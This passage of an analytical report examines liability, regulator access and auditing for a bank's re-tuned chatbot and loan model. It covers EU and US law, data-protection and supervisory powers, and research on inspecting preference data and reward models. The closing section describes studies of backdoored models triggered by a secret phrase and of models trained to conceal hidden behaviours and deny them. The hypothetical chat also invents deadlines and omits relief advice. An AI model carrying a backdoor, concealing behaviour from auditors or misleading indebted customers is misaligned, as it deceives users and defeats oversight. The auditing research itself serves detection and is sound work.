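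Wagner points out that this right exists only within a lawsuit and only against the defendant. She cannot use it to get the developer's test results if she sues only the bank, or the bank's comparisons if she sues only the developer. He also expects the rule to have some effect before trial, because a company with good evidence may show it early to discourage a hopeless claim.

The judge must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by, for example, restricting who attends a hearing. Wagner wants Germany to go further and let only the court and neutral experts see the most sensitive material. That rule would suit preference data, which contain other customers' messages as well as the bank's secrets.

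The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill on which Wagner was commenting, assumes about 1,000 disclosure requests a year, each taking a company 40 minutes. That might be enough time to find a test certificate, but nobody could explain in 40 minutes how a reward model came to favour urgent replies.

Under the Directive, the court must presume a defect if the bank fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered. It must also presume one if the customer shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered, or that an obvious malfunction caused the harm. An invented deadline might count as an obvious malfunction, but a polite answer that left something out would not. Once she has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused her harm if the harm is typical of such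 a defect.

If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely for the court to presume it. She need not explain how the model works. The bank can rebut each of these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", and that this wording may conflict with the Directive, which generally forbids stricter or looser national rules.

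A bank that deletes its comparisons early may benefit from these rules. The duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it is unclear whether the presumption applies to records that no longer exist. Whether the missing records count against the bank would depend on national procedural law.

### Claims outside the Directive

The Directive leaves other claims intact, and several suit the bank's customers better.

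**Consumer law** is probably the best route for the customer in arrears. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids businesses to omit material information that the average consumer needs for a decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Such decisions include whether to make a payment. The Court of Justice applied the directive to debt collection in *Gelvora* (2017). Since 2022, member states have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to remedies, including compensation. The customer need not prove that anyone meant to mislead her. The bank would argue that the right to ask for relief was not material, or that its letters had already explained it.

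The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, also requires lenders to show reasonable forbearance, where appropriate, before starting enforcement. It mostly covers new loans, so an older loan would fall under earlier rules. National law determines whether a breach entitles the borrower to damages.

**Discrimination law** fits the case of the refused applicant. EU law forbids discrimination in services on grounds of sex and of racial or ethnic origin, and many countries add other grounds. Once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the bank has to disprove it. But the most useful facts concern how the model treated other people, which the applicant can't learn from a single refusal.

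**Data protection law** covers both financial and non-financial damage, but the claimant has to prove a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation. An applicant might prove one if the bank in effect let the model decide without the required safeguards. The customer in arrears has a weaker case, because her complaint is about information she did not receive rather than misuse of her data.

Negligence and contract claims depend on national law. German negligence law generally doesn't cover purely financial loss, while French law allows such claims more readily. The customer could also argue that the bank breached a contractual duty to take reasonable account of her interests. The evidence of fault would be fairly good if she could get it, since the bank could have noticed the missing advice in its own comparisons.

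The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to ease fault-based claims, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The directive would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and allowed courts to presume causation in some cases. The refused applicant could have used the right to evidence, but the customer in arrears probably could not, because the chat is not clearly high-risk. Wagner welcomes the withdrawal, but calls it absurd that German law gives some claimants a right to evidence and denies it to others with severe injuries. He proposes extending that right to every civil claim, which would help the bank's customer more than the directive would have.

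### Components and alterations in US law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and three doctrines could protect a developer whose model someone else re-tuned.

A component maker is generally liable only if the component is defective, or if the maker takes a substantial part in integrating it into a product and the integration makes that product defective. A model developer might take a substantial part in integration if it places engineers in the customer's office, but it does not if it only publishes weights for strangers to download.

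Under the sophisticated-user doctrine, a supplier need not warn professionals about dangers that they know or should know. A bank with machine-learning engineers should know by now that tuning can damage a model's safeguards, but it cannot be expected to know about a particular flaw that the developer kept to itself.

A maker can also argue that someone substantially altered the product after its release. Many states reject this defense if the alteration was foreseeable. A developer that publishes fine-tuning instructions could hardly claim that tuning was unforeseeable, but it could argue that it did not foresee collections staff doing the training. These doctrines mostly matter for injury and property damage, since US courts usually reject product liability claims for purely financial loss.

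*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether an upstream company can be liable for harm caused by an app that uses its models. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI's chatbots heavily, took his own life. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker, because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

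Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the decision remains one trial court's view of what she alleged. The court distinguished design from ideas, much as Wagner distinguishes software from information, but the court's distinction leaves more room for a claim. A claimant could describe the choice of judges, the comparisons and beta as design decisions even though the harm reached her as text. The ruling is less useful against the developer of a downloaded model, because that developer normally has no part in the integration.

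In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that screening tools from Workday, a software vendor, rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed him to argue that Workday was liable as the employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated, and no court appears to have done so since.

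If other courts applied the same reasoning to lending, a company that re-tuned a model and used it to screen applicants for several banks could be liable for discrimination along with those banks. The original developer is less likely to be liable on this reasoning, because no lender has delegated anything to it. The hypothetical bank makes its own decisions, so it can be liable for them without an agency theory.

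The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create federal product liability for AI. A deployer that substantially modified a product or intentionally misused it would be liable as a developer. A court would have to decide whether a permissive licence, which allows every change in advance, exempted a bank that re-tuned a model from that rule. The bill also counts financial injury as harm, so it could help a borrower whom the EU's Directive leaves out. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and has not become law.

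### The bank's preferences or a hidden flaw

The missing advice about relief comes from the bank's preferences. Suppose instead that the base model sometimes tells people who mention an illness that a court has already ruled against them. The developer noticed this in testing but left it out of the documentation, and the bank's tuning didn't change how often it happens. The table compares the two cases.

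| | The bank's preferences | Undisclosed flaw in the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Best evidence | Judging instructions, comparisons and beta | The same replies from an untouched copy; the developer's test records |
| EU Directive, if the customer is injured | Bank; the developer can blame the design of the chat | Bank and developer, unless the developer is exempt |
| US product liability, if the customer is injured | Bank; the developer can point to the alteration | Developer has weak defences; the bank may also be liable |
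| Purely financial loss | Mainly the bank, under consumer or contract law | Still mainly the bank, which might try to recover from the developer |

Running the customer's messages through an untouched copy of the base model would usually show which case applies. The bank can do this easily if it kept the copy, and so can the customer, but only if she learns which base model the bank used.

Some harms come from both the original model and the tuning. In the earlier example of the invented deadline, the developer's model gave such replies 2 percent of the time, and the bank's tuning raised that to about 5 percent at a beta of 1 and 99.8 percent at a beta of 0.1. By the formula for causation, tuning accounts for about 62 percent of the invented deadlines at the higher beta and 98 percent at the lower one. If both companies were liable, the Directive would let an injured customer recover full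 compensation from either, and the companies would divide the liability afterwards.

Either company might argue that nobody could have discovered the fault when the product went into service. The Directive allows this defence in principle, and Germany keeps it, but the test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company knew. Wagner reports that no manufacturer is known to have used the defence successfully in Germany in 40 years. It is unlikely to work for the bank, because published research already describes what tuning can do by accident.

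### Indemnities and insurance

Companies can agree on who bears the final cost. Suppose a court holds the bank and the developer jointly liable for €60,000 and attributes two-thirds of the harm to the bank. The customer can collect the whole sum from the bank, which can then claim €20,000 from the developer. Under the German bill, these shares depend mainly on who predominantly caused the harm.

An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's loss, changes only this last step. If the bank had agreed to indemnify the developer, as Llama's terms require, the bank would probably bear the full €60,000. If the developer had agreed to indemnify the bank for hidden flaws, the developer might bear it all. The customer would receive €60,000 either way. The Directive forbids any contract term that limits or excludes liability towards an injured person, so an "as is" clause in the licence does not affect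 her claim.

The same clause might still matter between the companies. Wagner explains that businesses are generally free to waive claims against each other, although German courts can review such waivers in standard terms. The Directive expressly allows a waiver in favour of small software makers. It is less certain that a general disclaimer in an Apache licence waives the bank's right to a contribution from a large developer.

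Insurance spreads the cost further. The bank's insurer pays what the policy covers, less the agreed excess, and can usually take over the bank's claim against the developer. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and technology policies against the new rules. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for German insurance brokers, warns that existing policies may leave gaps. In the United States, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

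A bank's insurance may not pay if the bank told its insurer that it uses a chatbot, but not that it re-tuned the model on its collections staff's choices. The bank could probably pay the €60,000 from its own funds. A small vendor that sold the same model to twenty lenders might go bankrupt, leaving the injured customer with a claim worth very little.

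## Who may demand to see private preference data

A court can order the bank to disclose evidence once a customer has sued. Regulators, employees and researchers may want the same records when nobody has sued, and their rights to see them differ widely.

### What an inspector would need

To find out why the bank's model rarely mentions relief, an inspector would need the judging instructions, the comparisons, the identities of the staff who made them and any comparisons engineers discarded. The inspector would also need the reward model, the training settings and the test results.

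The finished weights can't replace these records. Suppose the inspector compares the bank's model with the public base model and finds that tuning raised the share of pay-now replies from 20 to 43 percent, which triples the odds. In the idealised tuning formula,

change in odds = exp(reward gap / β)

so the inspector can work out the ratio of the reward gap to beta, but neither number. If beta was 1, the staff preferred the pay-now reply 75 percent of the time. If beta was 0.1, they preferred it only 53 percent of the time. The model would behave identically in both cases. But in the first, the cause is mostly the staff's preference, and in the second, it is an engineer's setting that turned near-indifference into a habit.

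The inspector needs the reward model the bank used as well as the comparisons it was trained on. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, however much data there is. Two reward models trained on the bank's comparisons might therefore agree about ordinary replies and disagree about invented deadlines.

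Some purposes require less access. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the exact reward often doesn't matter if every plausible candidate leads to the same outcome. An inspector who only needs to show that the chat omits relief can send it a few thousand messages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares this kind of testing to crash-testing a car, whereas access to the weights is like inspecting every component. Both kinds of access cover the specific model in use, but neither reveals the developer's intent, which can affect culpability.

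An inspector may not be able to tell from the weights that records are missing, either. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) tested whether an auditor could tell which prompts a model had trained on. Prompts that the model always or never answered correctly, both before and after training, left only weak traces. The experiment used task checkers, not preference data, but it gives an inspector little reason to expect to detect missing records from the weights.

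### Market surveillance authorities

Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that check whether AI systems comply with the AI Act. When a bank uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services, the authority is normally the bank's financial supervisor, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*. Even without suspecting a breach, the supervisor can demand full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets where relevant and necessary for its tasks, remotely if appropriate.

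Source code is harder to get. The authority can obtain it only if it makes a reasoned request, needs the code to assess conformity, and has found tests and documents insufficient.

The supervisor could learn a good deal from the documentation alone. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires signed test reports and a description of what the system is "designed to optimise for" and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned its data. An accurate entry for the bank's loan tool would state that the bank optimised it for replies that collections staff preferred.

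*Rule of Thumb* (2026), a paper on explaining AI systems from partial information, reads Article 74 as normally excluding full access to the model, which would prevent regulators from testing it on new data. That reading seems too narrow, because the article preserves the authorities' powers under the EU's general market surveillance regulation, including powers to demand technical data, obtain access to embedded software and inspect premises without notice.

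Timing is a larger obstacle. Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, the special right to see data sets covers few systems, if any. Launching the loan tool in November 2027 might let the bank avoid inspection as well as the high-risk duties, because the exemption for older systems in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers everything in the Act except its prohibitions.

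The Act also excludes development work before a system enters service, under a provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). So the supervisor could not use Article 74 while staff were still making comparisons, or on a model the bank abandoned before launch.

The arrears chat is probably not high-risk, so the right to see its data sets does not apply. A market surveillance authority could still use its general powers if it suspected a prohibited practice, such as exploiting a customer's financial distress with invented deadlines. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* explains that anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the authority. A complaint may prompt an inspection, but it does not entitle the customer to see the findings.

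### Whether comparisons count as training data

The supervisor's access to the loan tool's comparisons depends partly on whether they count as training data. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines training data as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". The bank used the comparisons to fit the reward model's parameters, so it could argue that only the prompts and replies used in the tuning itself are training data for the loan tool.

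The comparisons are better read as training data, because they shaped the loan tool's parameters through the scores, and the definition does not require data to act on those parameters directly. The bank's reading would also let an engineer control the supervisor's access by choosing a training method, because comparisons used in DPO are plainly training data.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) supports the broad reading because it covers data from every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. But it interprets a different duty, which is to publish a summary of the training content of general-purpose models. The Commission's compute guidelines also let some developers exclude reward models from their compute totals. No court appears to have decided the point.

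If engineers filtered out the quarter of choices that favoured relief, those choices are not training data even on the broad reading, because they were never used to fit any parameter, in the reward model or elsewhere. The documentation has to describe the cleaning method, so the supervisor could learn that a filter existed and then try to obtain the deleted choices under its general powers.

The reward model is also hard to classify. It is not a data set, and it is doubtful whether its weights are "source code of the high-risk AI system". The supervisor would do better to ask for it as technical information needed to check compliance.

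### Bodies protecting fundamental rights

Equality bodies and other national authorities that protect fundamental rights can seek access separately under Article 77. The published list includes 208 of them, according to CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. An equality body might use Article 77 if several applicants from one ethnic group complained about being refused loans.

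The requesting body must need the information to fulfil its mandate. Since the Omnibus, it has to ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the bank where necessary and without undue delay. Before the change, the article let these bodies request documentation directly. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

Article 77 covers information and documentation "created or maintained" under the AI Act, which clearly includes the technical documentation for the loan tool. It may not cover the raw comparisons, because the bank made them to train a model, not to comply with the Act. If the documents are insufficient, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 77*). For a discrimination complaint, a test that changes only the applicant's apparent origin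 may be more useful than the comparisons.

### The Commission

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risk. It can do so through a programming interface or the source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts.

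These powers apply to the original developer's preference data but not to the bank's, because the bank used too little compute to become the model's provider. If it did become one, the Commission could ask for the bank's preference comparisons.

The AI Office can also order a company whose AI system it supervises directly to explain that system and keep data needed for an investigation. The Office does not directly supervise the bank's loan tool, and Article 74 does not give the bank's supervisor an equally explicit power to stop the bank from deleting comparisons.

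### Data protection authorities

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both the arrears chat and the loan tool because it applies to the processing of personal data, regardless of a system's risk class. A data protection authority can act on a complaint or on its own initiative. It can obtain access to the personal data involved, enter the bank's premises where national procedure allows, and order the bank to provide any information the authority needs for its tasks.

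The bank's comparisons contain customers' messages, which often reveal a job loss or an illness. They also contain information about employees. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data of both the candidate and the examiner. By the same logic, a record that a named employee chose the pay-now reply is personal data about that employee.

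The authority is concerned with lawful processing, so it would ask whether the bank had a legal basis for using the messages and whether it kept them too long. The bank could follow all these rules and still build a reward model that trains the chat not to mention relief. The GDPR also stops applying to comparisons once the bank has made them truly anonymous, although removing names from detailed messages about debt is rarely enough.

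### Financial supervisors

A bank's prudential supervisor has the broadest practical access. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area directly, and national authorities supervise the rest. Both can require records, question staff and inspect premises for any supervisory task, without first deciding whether a chat is high-risk or whether a comparison is training data.

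Under European Banking Authority guidelines, lenders should also understand the data, assumptions and limitations of the models they use in credit decisions. A supervisor could reasonably ask why a model that assesses loan applicants learned only from collections chats. Prudential supervisors are less likely to look into the arrears chat, because they are mainly concerned with whether a bank is sound. In many countries, a separate consumer or conduct authority with its own powers to demand documents would investigate misleading replies.

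The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, extends inspection to banks' outside technology suppliers. When a supplier supports a critical or important function, its contract must give the bank and the bank's supervisors the right to inspect and audit it. These rights would cover a company that hosted the bank's tuning. They probably do not cover the original developer, which published the model's files but provides no continuing service.

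### What everyone else can ask for

**The original developer** has no general right to see the preference comparisons. Its licence contains no audit clause, and the cooperation duties in Article 25 of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk text) help the company building the high-risk system get information from its suppliers, not the reverse.

**Business customers** can negotiate for access. If another lender bought the bank's re-tuned model for its own high-risk loan system, the written agreement that Article 25 requires could cover the preference comparisons, but a description and test results might be enough to meet that requirement.

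**Workers' representatives** mainly have rights over how the employer treats staff. In Germany, a works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees, which could include software that logs who made each choice and when. It can also call in an expert when it has to assess an employer's use of AI. These rights could let it examine the judging process, but they don't give it a general power to decide what the bank's model should favour.

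**Affected people** can ask for their own data, so a customer whose message became part of a comparison could request a copy of it. The customer who lost her job can request her conversation, but if the bank collected its comparisons before she contacted it, none of them concern her. A refused loan applicant may be entitled to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people subject to automated credit decisions must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied. The ruling does not entitle them to other customers' messages.

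**Independent researchers** have no comparable right. *Rule of Thumb* describes Article 40 of the Digital Services Act as a rare exception because it gives vetted researchers access to data from very large platforms. A researcher studying the bank would have to test the public chat, find volunteers willing to share conversations, or persuade the bank to cooperate.

### Reasons to refuse

The bank has legitimate reasons to keep some of this material private. The judging instructions may reveal its collections strategy to competitors, and a borrower who knew which phrases led to better terms could use them dishonestly. On trade secrets generally, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns against dismissing the risks of disclosure lightly and favours confidential disclosure to authorities.

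Trade secrecy is a strong objection to publishing preference data but a weak one to letting authorities or courts inspect it. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires authorities to protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data and delete the data when it is no longer needed. According to Margoni and King (2026), the rules for general-purpose models similarly limit sensitive information to narrower audiences, under confidentiality. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court ruled that a company invoking trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

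Banking secrecy protects customers, so a bank normally cannot show their messages to the original developer or a researcher without a legal basis. A supervisor acting within its powers can get access more easily. Medical secrecy can be a stronger barrier. The GDPR lets member states set special rules for data protection authorities' access to data and premises where professional secrecy applies, and these could limit an authority's access if a hospital re-tuned a model on clinicians' choices.

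The staff who made the comparisons also need protection. An employee who consistently chose relief might fear her manager's reaction, and replacing her name with a code would not help much if only three people worked that shift. But an inspector may need to know whether the disagreement came from a few people or from everyone. The company could usually meet both needs by giving the inspector codes and job roles and keeping the names with someone outside the collections department.

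### Sovereign infrastructure and state bodies

Because the bank keeps the comparisons in its own data centre, the original developer cannot see them, and foreign authorities have one fewer way to obtain them. The US CLOUD Act, for example, lets American authorities use legal process to obtain data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, even if the data are stored abroad. They cannot obtain the comparisons this way if no such provider holds them, though a bank with a branch in Denver could still receive an order itself.

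Sovereign hosting does not reduce the home regulator's powers, so it would be a poor reason for the bank to refuse the regulator's demands. Those powers apply to the bank as a regulated company, wherever it keeps its files, and an inspector can visit the data centre.

When the enterprise is a state body, its inspector is part of the same state. A welfare agency that re-tuned a model to recover overpaid benefits would not answer to a banking supervisor, but the data protection authority could still investigate it. The EU AI Act makes data protection authorities, or bodies that meet similar conditions, responsible for supervising certain high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and justice. It makes the European Data Protection Supervisor responsible for supervising EU institutions. Under Article 78, police, immigration and asylum authorities that provide certain high-risk systems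 keep the technical documentation on their own premises, where only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it.

The Act's powers do not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. There is a serious reason for secrecy, since an intelligence agency's preference data might reveal what its analysts look for. But the exclusion depends on how a system is used, so an agency could not rely on it for an ordinary benefits chatbot just because the model ran in a secure government data centre.

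Freedom of information laws may let a journalist request a public body's judging instructions or test results, subject to exemptions, but a private bank usually has no duty to disclose such material to the public.

### The bank's two uses

The table shows how far the powers extend to each kind of record. In the loan column, we assume that the high-risk rules already apply to the loan tool. In the chat column, "general powers" means the powers that prudential, consumer and market surveillance authorities each have within their own remit.

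| Record | Loan tool | Arrears chat |
|---|---|---|
| Judging instructions | Documentation must describe labelling procedures | General powers |
| Comparisons used in training | Probably covered by Article 74; clearly covered with DPO | General powers; data protection authority if they contain personal data |
| Who judged | Data protection authority; supervisor if necessary | Data protection authority; general powers |
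| Discarded comparisons | Not training data; general powers may reach them | General powers; data protection authority if they contain personal data |
| Reward model | No express right; supervisor can ask for it as technical information | General powers |
| Beta and other settings | Documentation must explain key design choices and relevant parameters | General powers |
| Test results | Documentation must include signed reports | General powers, if the bank kept them |

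No authority has an express right to see the preference data behind the arrears chat. The bank's supervisor could probably obtain it, but a debt-collection agency using the same model might have no prudential supervisor. If the agency's preference data were anonymous, the data protection authority would have no clear right to see it. A consumer or market surveillance authority would need to suspect a breach or have another task within its mandate that made the data relevant.

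The law also does not guarantee that the records will exist when someone asks for them. The AI Act will require the bank to keep the loan tool's technical documentation for ten years, but that duty does not expressly cover the raw comparisons, and the GDPR requires the bank to delete personal data it no longer needs. If the bank deletes the comparisons after training, the supervisor can read the bank's description of them but cannot check it against the data.

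## How private preference data and reward models can be audited

An auditor with permission to see the bank's 100,000 comparisons would need nearly 1,700 hours to read them at one a minute, and could not read the reward model at all because it consists of billions of numbers. Researchers have developed ways to summarise comparisons, probe reward models and measure what tuning changed. Most of this work uses public datasets or models with planted faults, so its results only roughly indicate what an auditor would find at a bank.

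### Describing what the judges preferred

In constitutional AI, a language model judges replies by a written list of principles. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this by inferring the principles from existing choices between replies. A language model reads each comparison and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to the comparisons, and the method keeps those that best predict the choices.

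The team tested the method on synthetic data and three public datasets. In one hard test, they reversed people's choices so that the worse reply was usually marked as preferred. GPT-4o derived principles from 65 of these comparisons and used them to predict another 65. It got 66 percent right, against 27 percent without the principles. With 324 comparisons in each set, the figures were 61 and 34 percent. The principles therefore captured an unusual preference, but GPT-4o still mispredicted over a third of the choices. By default, the method drops principles relevant to less than 10 percent of the data, so an auditor looking for rare threats or invented deadlines would have to lower that threshold.

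In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each reply in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes data with a few active features at a time, then finds 32 recurring differences, about four of which appear in a typical pair. A language model describes each difference in words, and a second model checks the description against other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each difference changes a reply's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

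The descriptions don't depend on anyone's choices, so the bank could use them before paying anyone to judge the pairs, to check whether enough pairs have one response that mentions relief and one that doesn't.

Across seven public datasets, the features predicted choices better than chance, with about two-thirds of the improvement that a trained reward model achieved. They also matched 60 percent of the judges' written reasons, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen features. The method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI.

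An auditor also has to read examples to see why judges rejected certain replies. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the judges were politically in the centre or on the left, so hostility to the environment probably wasn't the reason. The examples suggested that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these judgements could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant. Similarly, the bank's staff might have rejected replies about relief because many customers had only asked for their balance. An auditor should therefore look separately at customers who reported hardship.

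An auditor who already knows what to look for can measure it directly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested whether judges favour replies that validate the user, using

gap = share of pairs where the chosen reply validates more − share where it validates less

The gap was 10.6 points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The team also recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement, because agreeing with someone who is right is not flattery. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. A language model did the grading and matched the majority of human graders on 92 percent of 299 test items. The bank's auditor could measure relief the same way, provided the grading accounts for whether the customer needed it.

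The judges can also correct a description themselves. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, ask a language model for reasons to choose each option in a sample of pairs. The model condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or respect for tradition, and scores the options on each. The method then finds the direction in the embeddings that corresponds to each dimension. After a judge makes a choice, the software can display what it inferred and let the judge change it.

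The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each making 20 choices. Limiting the preference model to the named dimensions improved its predictions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with using the same number of random dimensions. Letting people confirm or remove inferences added another 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing for films, even though people preferred the resulting description of their taste in films. A person's approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate. The method suits AI replies less well, because the dimensions captured only 6 percent of the variation between them, compared with 15 percent for dilemmas. It could still be useful at the bank, where an employee who saw "prefers replies that leave out payment relief" on her screen might object while there was still time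 to change the data.

### Labels that an auditor can recompute

All these methods infer reasons after the fact. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) instead record the reasons as they create each label. A language model assigns each prompt a topic and answers nine yes-or-no questions about the prompt and each reply, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the reply refuses. Eight written rules turn the answers into a verdict on each reply, and the reply with the better verdict is labeled as preferred.

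Lyu and Rahmani recomputed all 465 labels in their training set from the language model's stored answers, without running the model again. This proves that the labels follow from the answers, but the answers can still be wrong. Six people classified 200 of the prompts, and the model's agreement with their most common answer ranged from 76 percent on whether the user wanted steps to 100 percent on whether the request was fictional. In all 43 of its errors on steps, the model answered yes where people answered no. It gave no usable answer for eight prompts, all harmful requests about self-harm. Replacing the model with each of two others flipped 46 and 40 of the 465 labels.

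With records like these, the bank's supervisor could see which rule made a response lose a comparison, such as a rule that ranks a payment date above advice. The collections staff's clicks come with no such explanation. To get one, the bank would have to replace the clicks with rules or make staff record their reasons, which would slow their work.

### Testing the reward model

An auditor can test the reward model without the preference comparisons, because it will score any text. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduced exhaustive token search, the method behind the earlier findings on inherited values. The auditor scores every token in the vocabulary, so she doesn't have to guess in advance which words matter. But the method only works for single-token replies, because longer ones are too numerous. Gemma 3's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens allows about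 69 billion two-token replies.

For full-length replies, an auditor can change one thing at a time. She could take polite replies that ask the customer to pay now and add a sentence to each saying that the customer may ask for a pause in payments. If the reward falls by 1.1 on average, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that staff would prefer the version without the sentence three times in four. She should also try adding a sentence of the same length about something unrelated, such as branch opening hours, in case the reward model gives longer replies lower scores whatever they say.

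To test a reward model for group bias, an auditor should take two customer messages that differ only in the customer's name and score a strict and a lenient reply to each. The auditor can then check whether the strict reply has a bigger advantage with one name than with the other. Comparing the scores of the same reply to both messages is less reliable, because training on comparisons only determines the differences between scores for replies to the same message, so a difference across messages may mean nothing.

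Paired statements can reveal a reward model's political leanings in a similar way. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay and colleagues used public reward models to score left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics, and found that the models tended to favour the left-leaning ones. This test matters more for a public body's chatbot than for one used in debt collection.

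A bank could also choose a reward model that is easier to inspect. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) presents one that bases its scores on features a language model can describe, including one that responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. An auditor could check which features lowered the score of a reply about relief. She would still need the paired test, because the descriptions are only a language model's summaries.

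### Comparing the tuned model with its base

Open weights help the auditor because she can download the base model and compare it with the bank's version, though how much she learns depends on her access.

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Text of replies | How often each model mentions relief | Behaviour that her test messages don't trigger |
| Scores for possible next tokens | Which words tuning made more or less likely, even if the replies look alike | Why tuning had that effect |
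| Weights | Where the model changed, and whether the audited file is the one in use | What staff preferred and how strongly |
| Training records | Instructions, choices, discarded pairs and beta | Whether the records are genuine |

Token scores reveal more than text because they show changes too small to alter the reply. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run ordinary web text through the original and tuned models and count which tokens' scores tuning raises most often. A model tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to over a third of the biases. At the bank, the auditor should also list the tokens whose scores fell most, because tuning there removed advice.

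A related method, *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), looks for the task in which someone has planted biased content. Its first stage needs only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position. The bank's public chat doesn't reveal even these, so an outside researcher would need the bank's help to use either method.

Access to a model's weights does not always help an auditor more than access to its outputs. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) planted a hidden rule in versions of a 270-million-parameter model. When a secret phrase appeared in the prompt, the model wrote code that contacted the wrong website. A script summarised the changes in the weights on one page, and a language model reviewed that page along with a brief on what the tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 tampered models and 7 of 320 clean ones. A page comparing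 the outputs of the original and tuned models on six sample tasks worked at least as well. With that page, the reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 tampered models.

The gap was much larger for adapters, the small sets of added weights that many enterprises train instead of the whole model. Of 48 tampered adapters, the reviewer caught none from the weights and 41 from the outputs. The brief also made a big difference. When it permitted the change of website, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the 47 fully tuned models. An auditor therefore needs to know what the bank intended, and the natural place to look is the bank's judging instructions. If the bank used them only to tell staff to secure payments, the loss of advice about relief could pass as intended.

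Bulut's models are much smaller than the bank's. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained further to deny it. An AI investigator could chat with each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of attempts. The most successful tool, which used a second AI model to write many text openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that examine the model's internals helped in some cases but did less well overall.

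Models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations were harder to audit than those trained on documents describing it. The bank's tuning is more like training on conversations. But nobody has trained the bank's model to hide anything, and the auditor knows to ask about relief.

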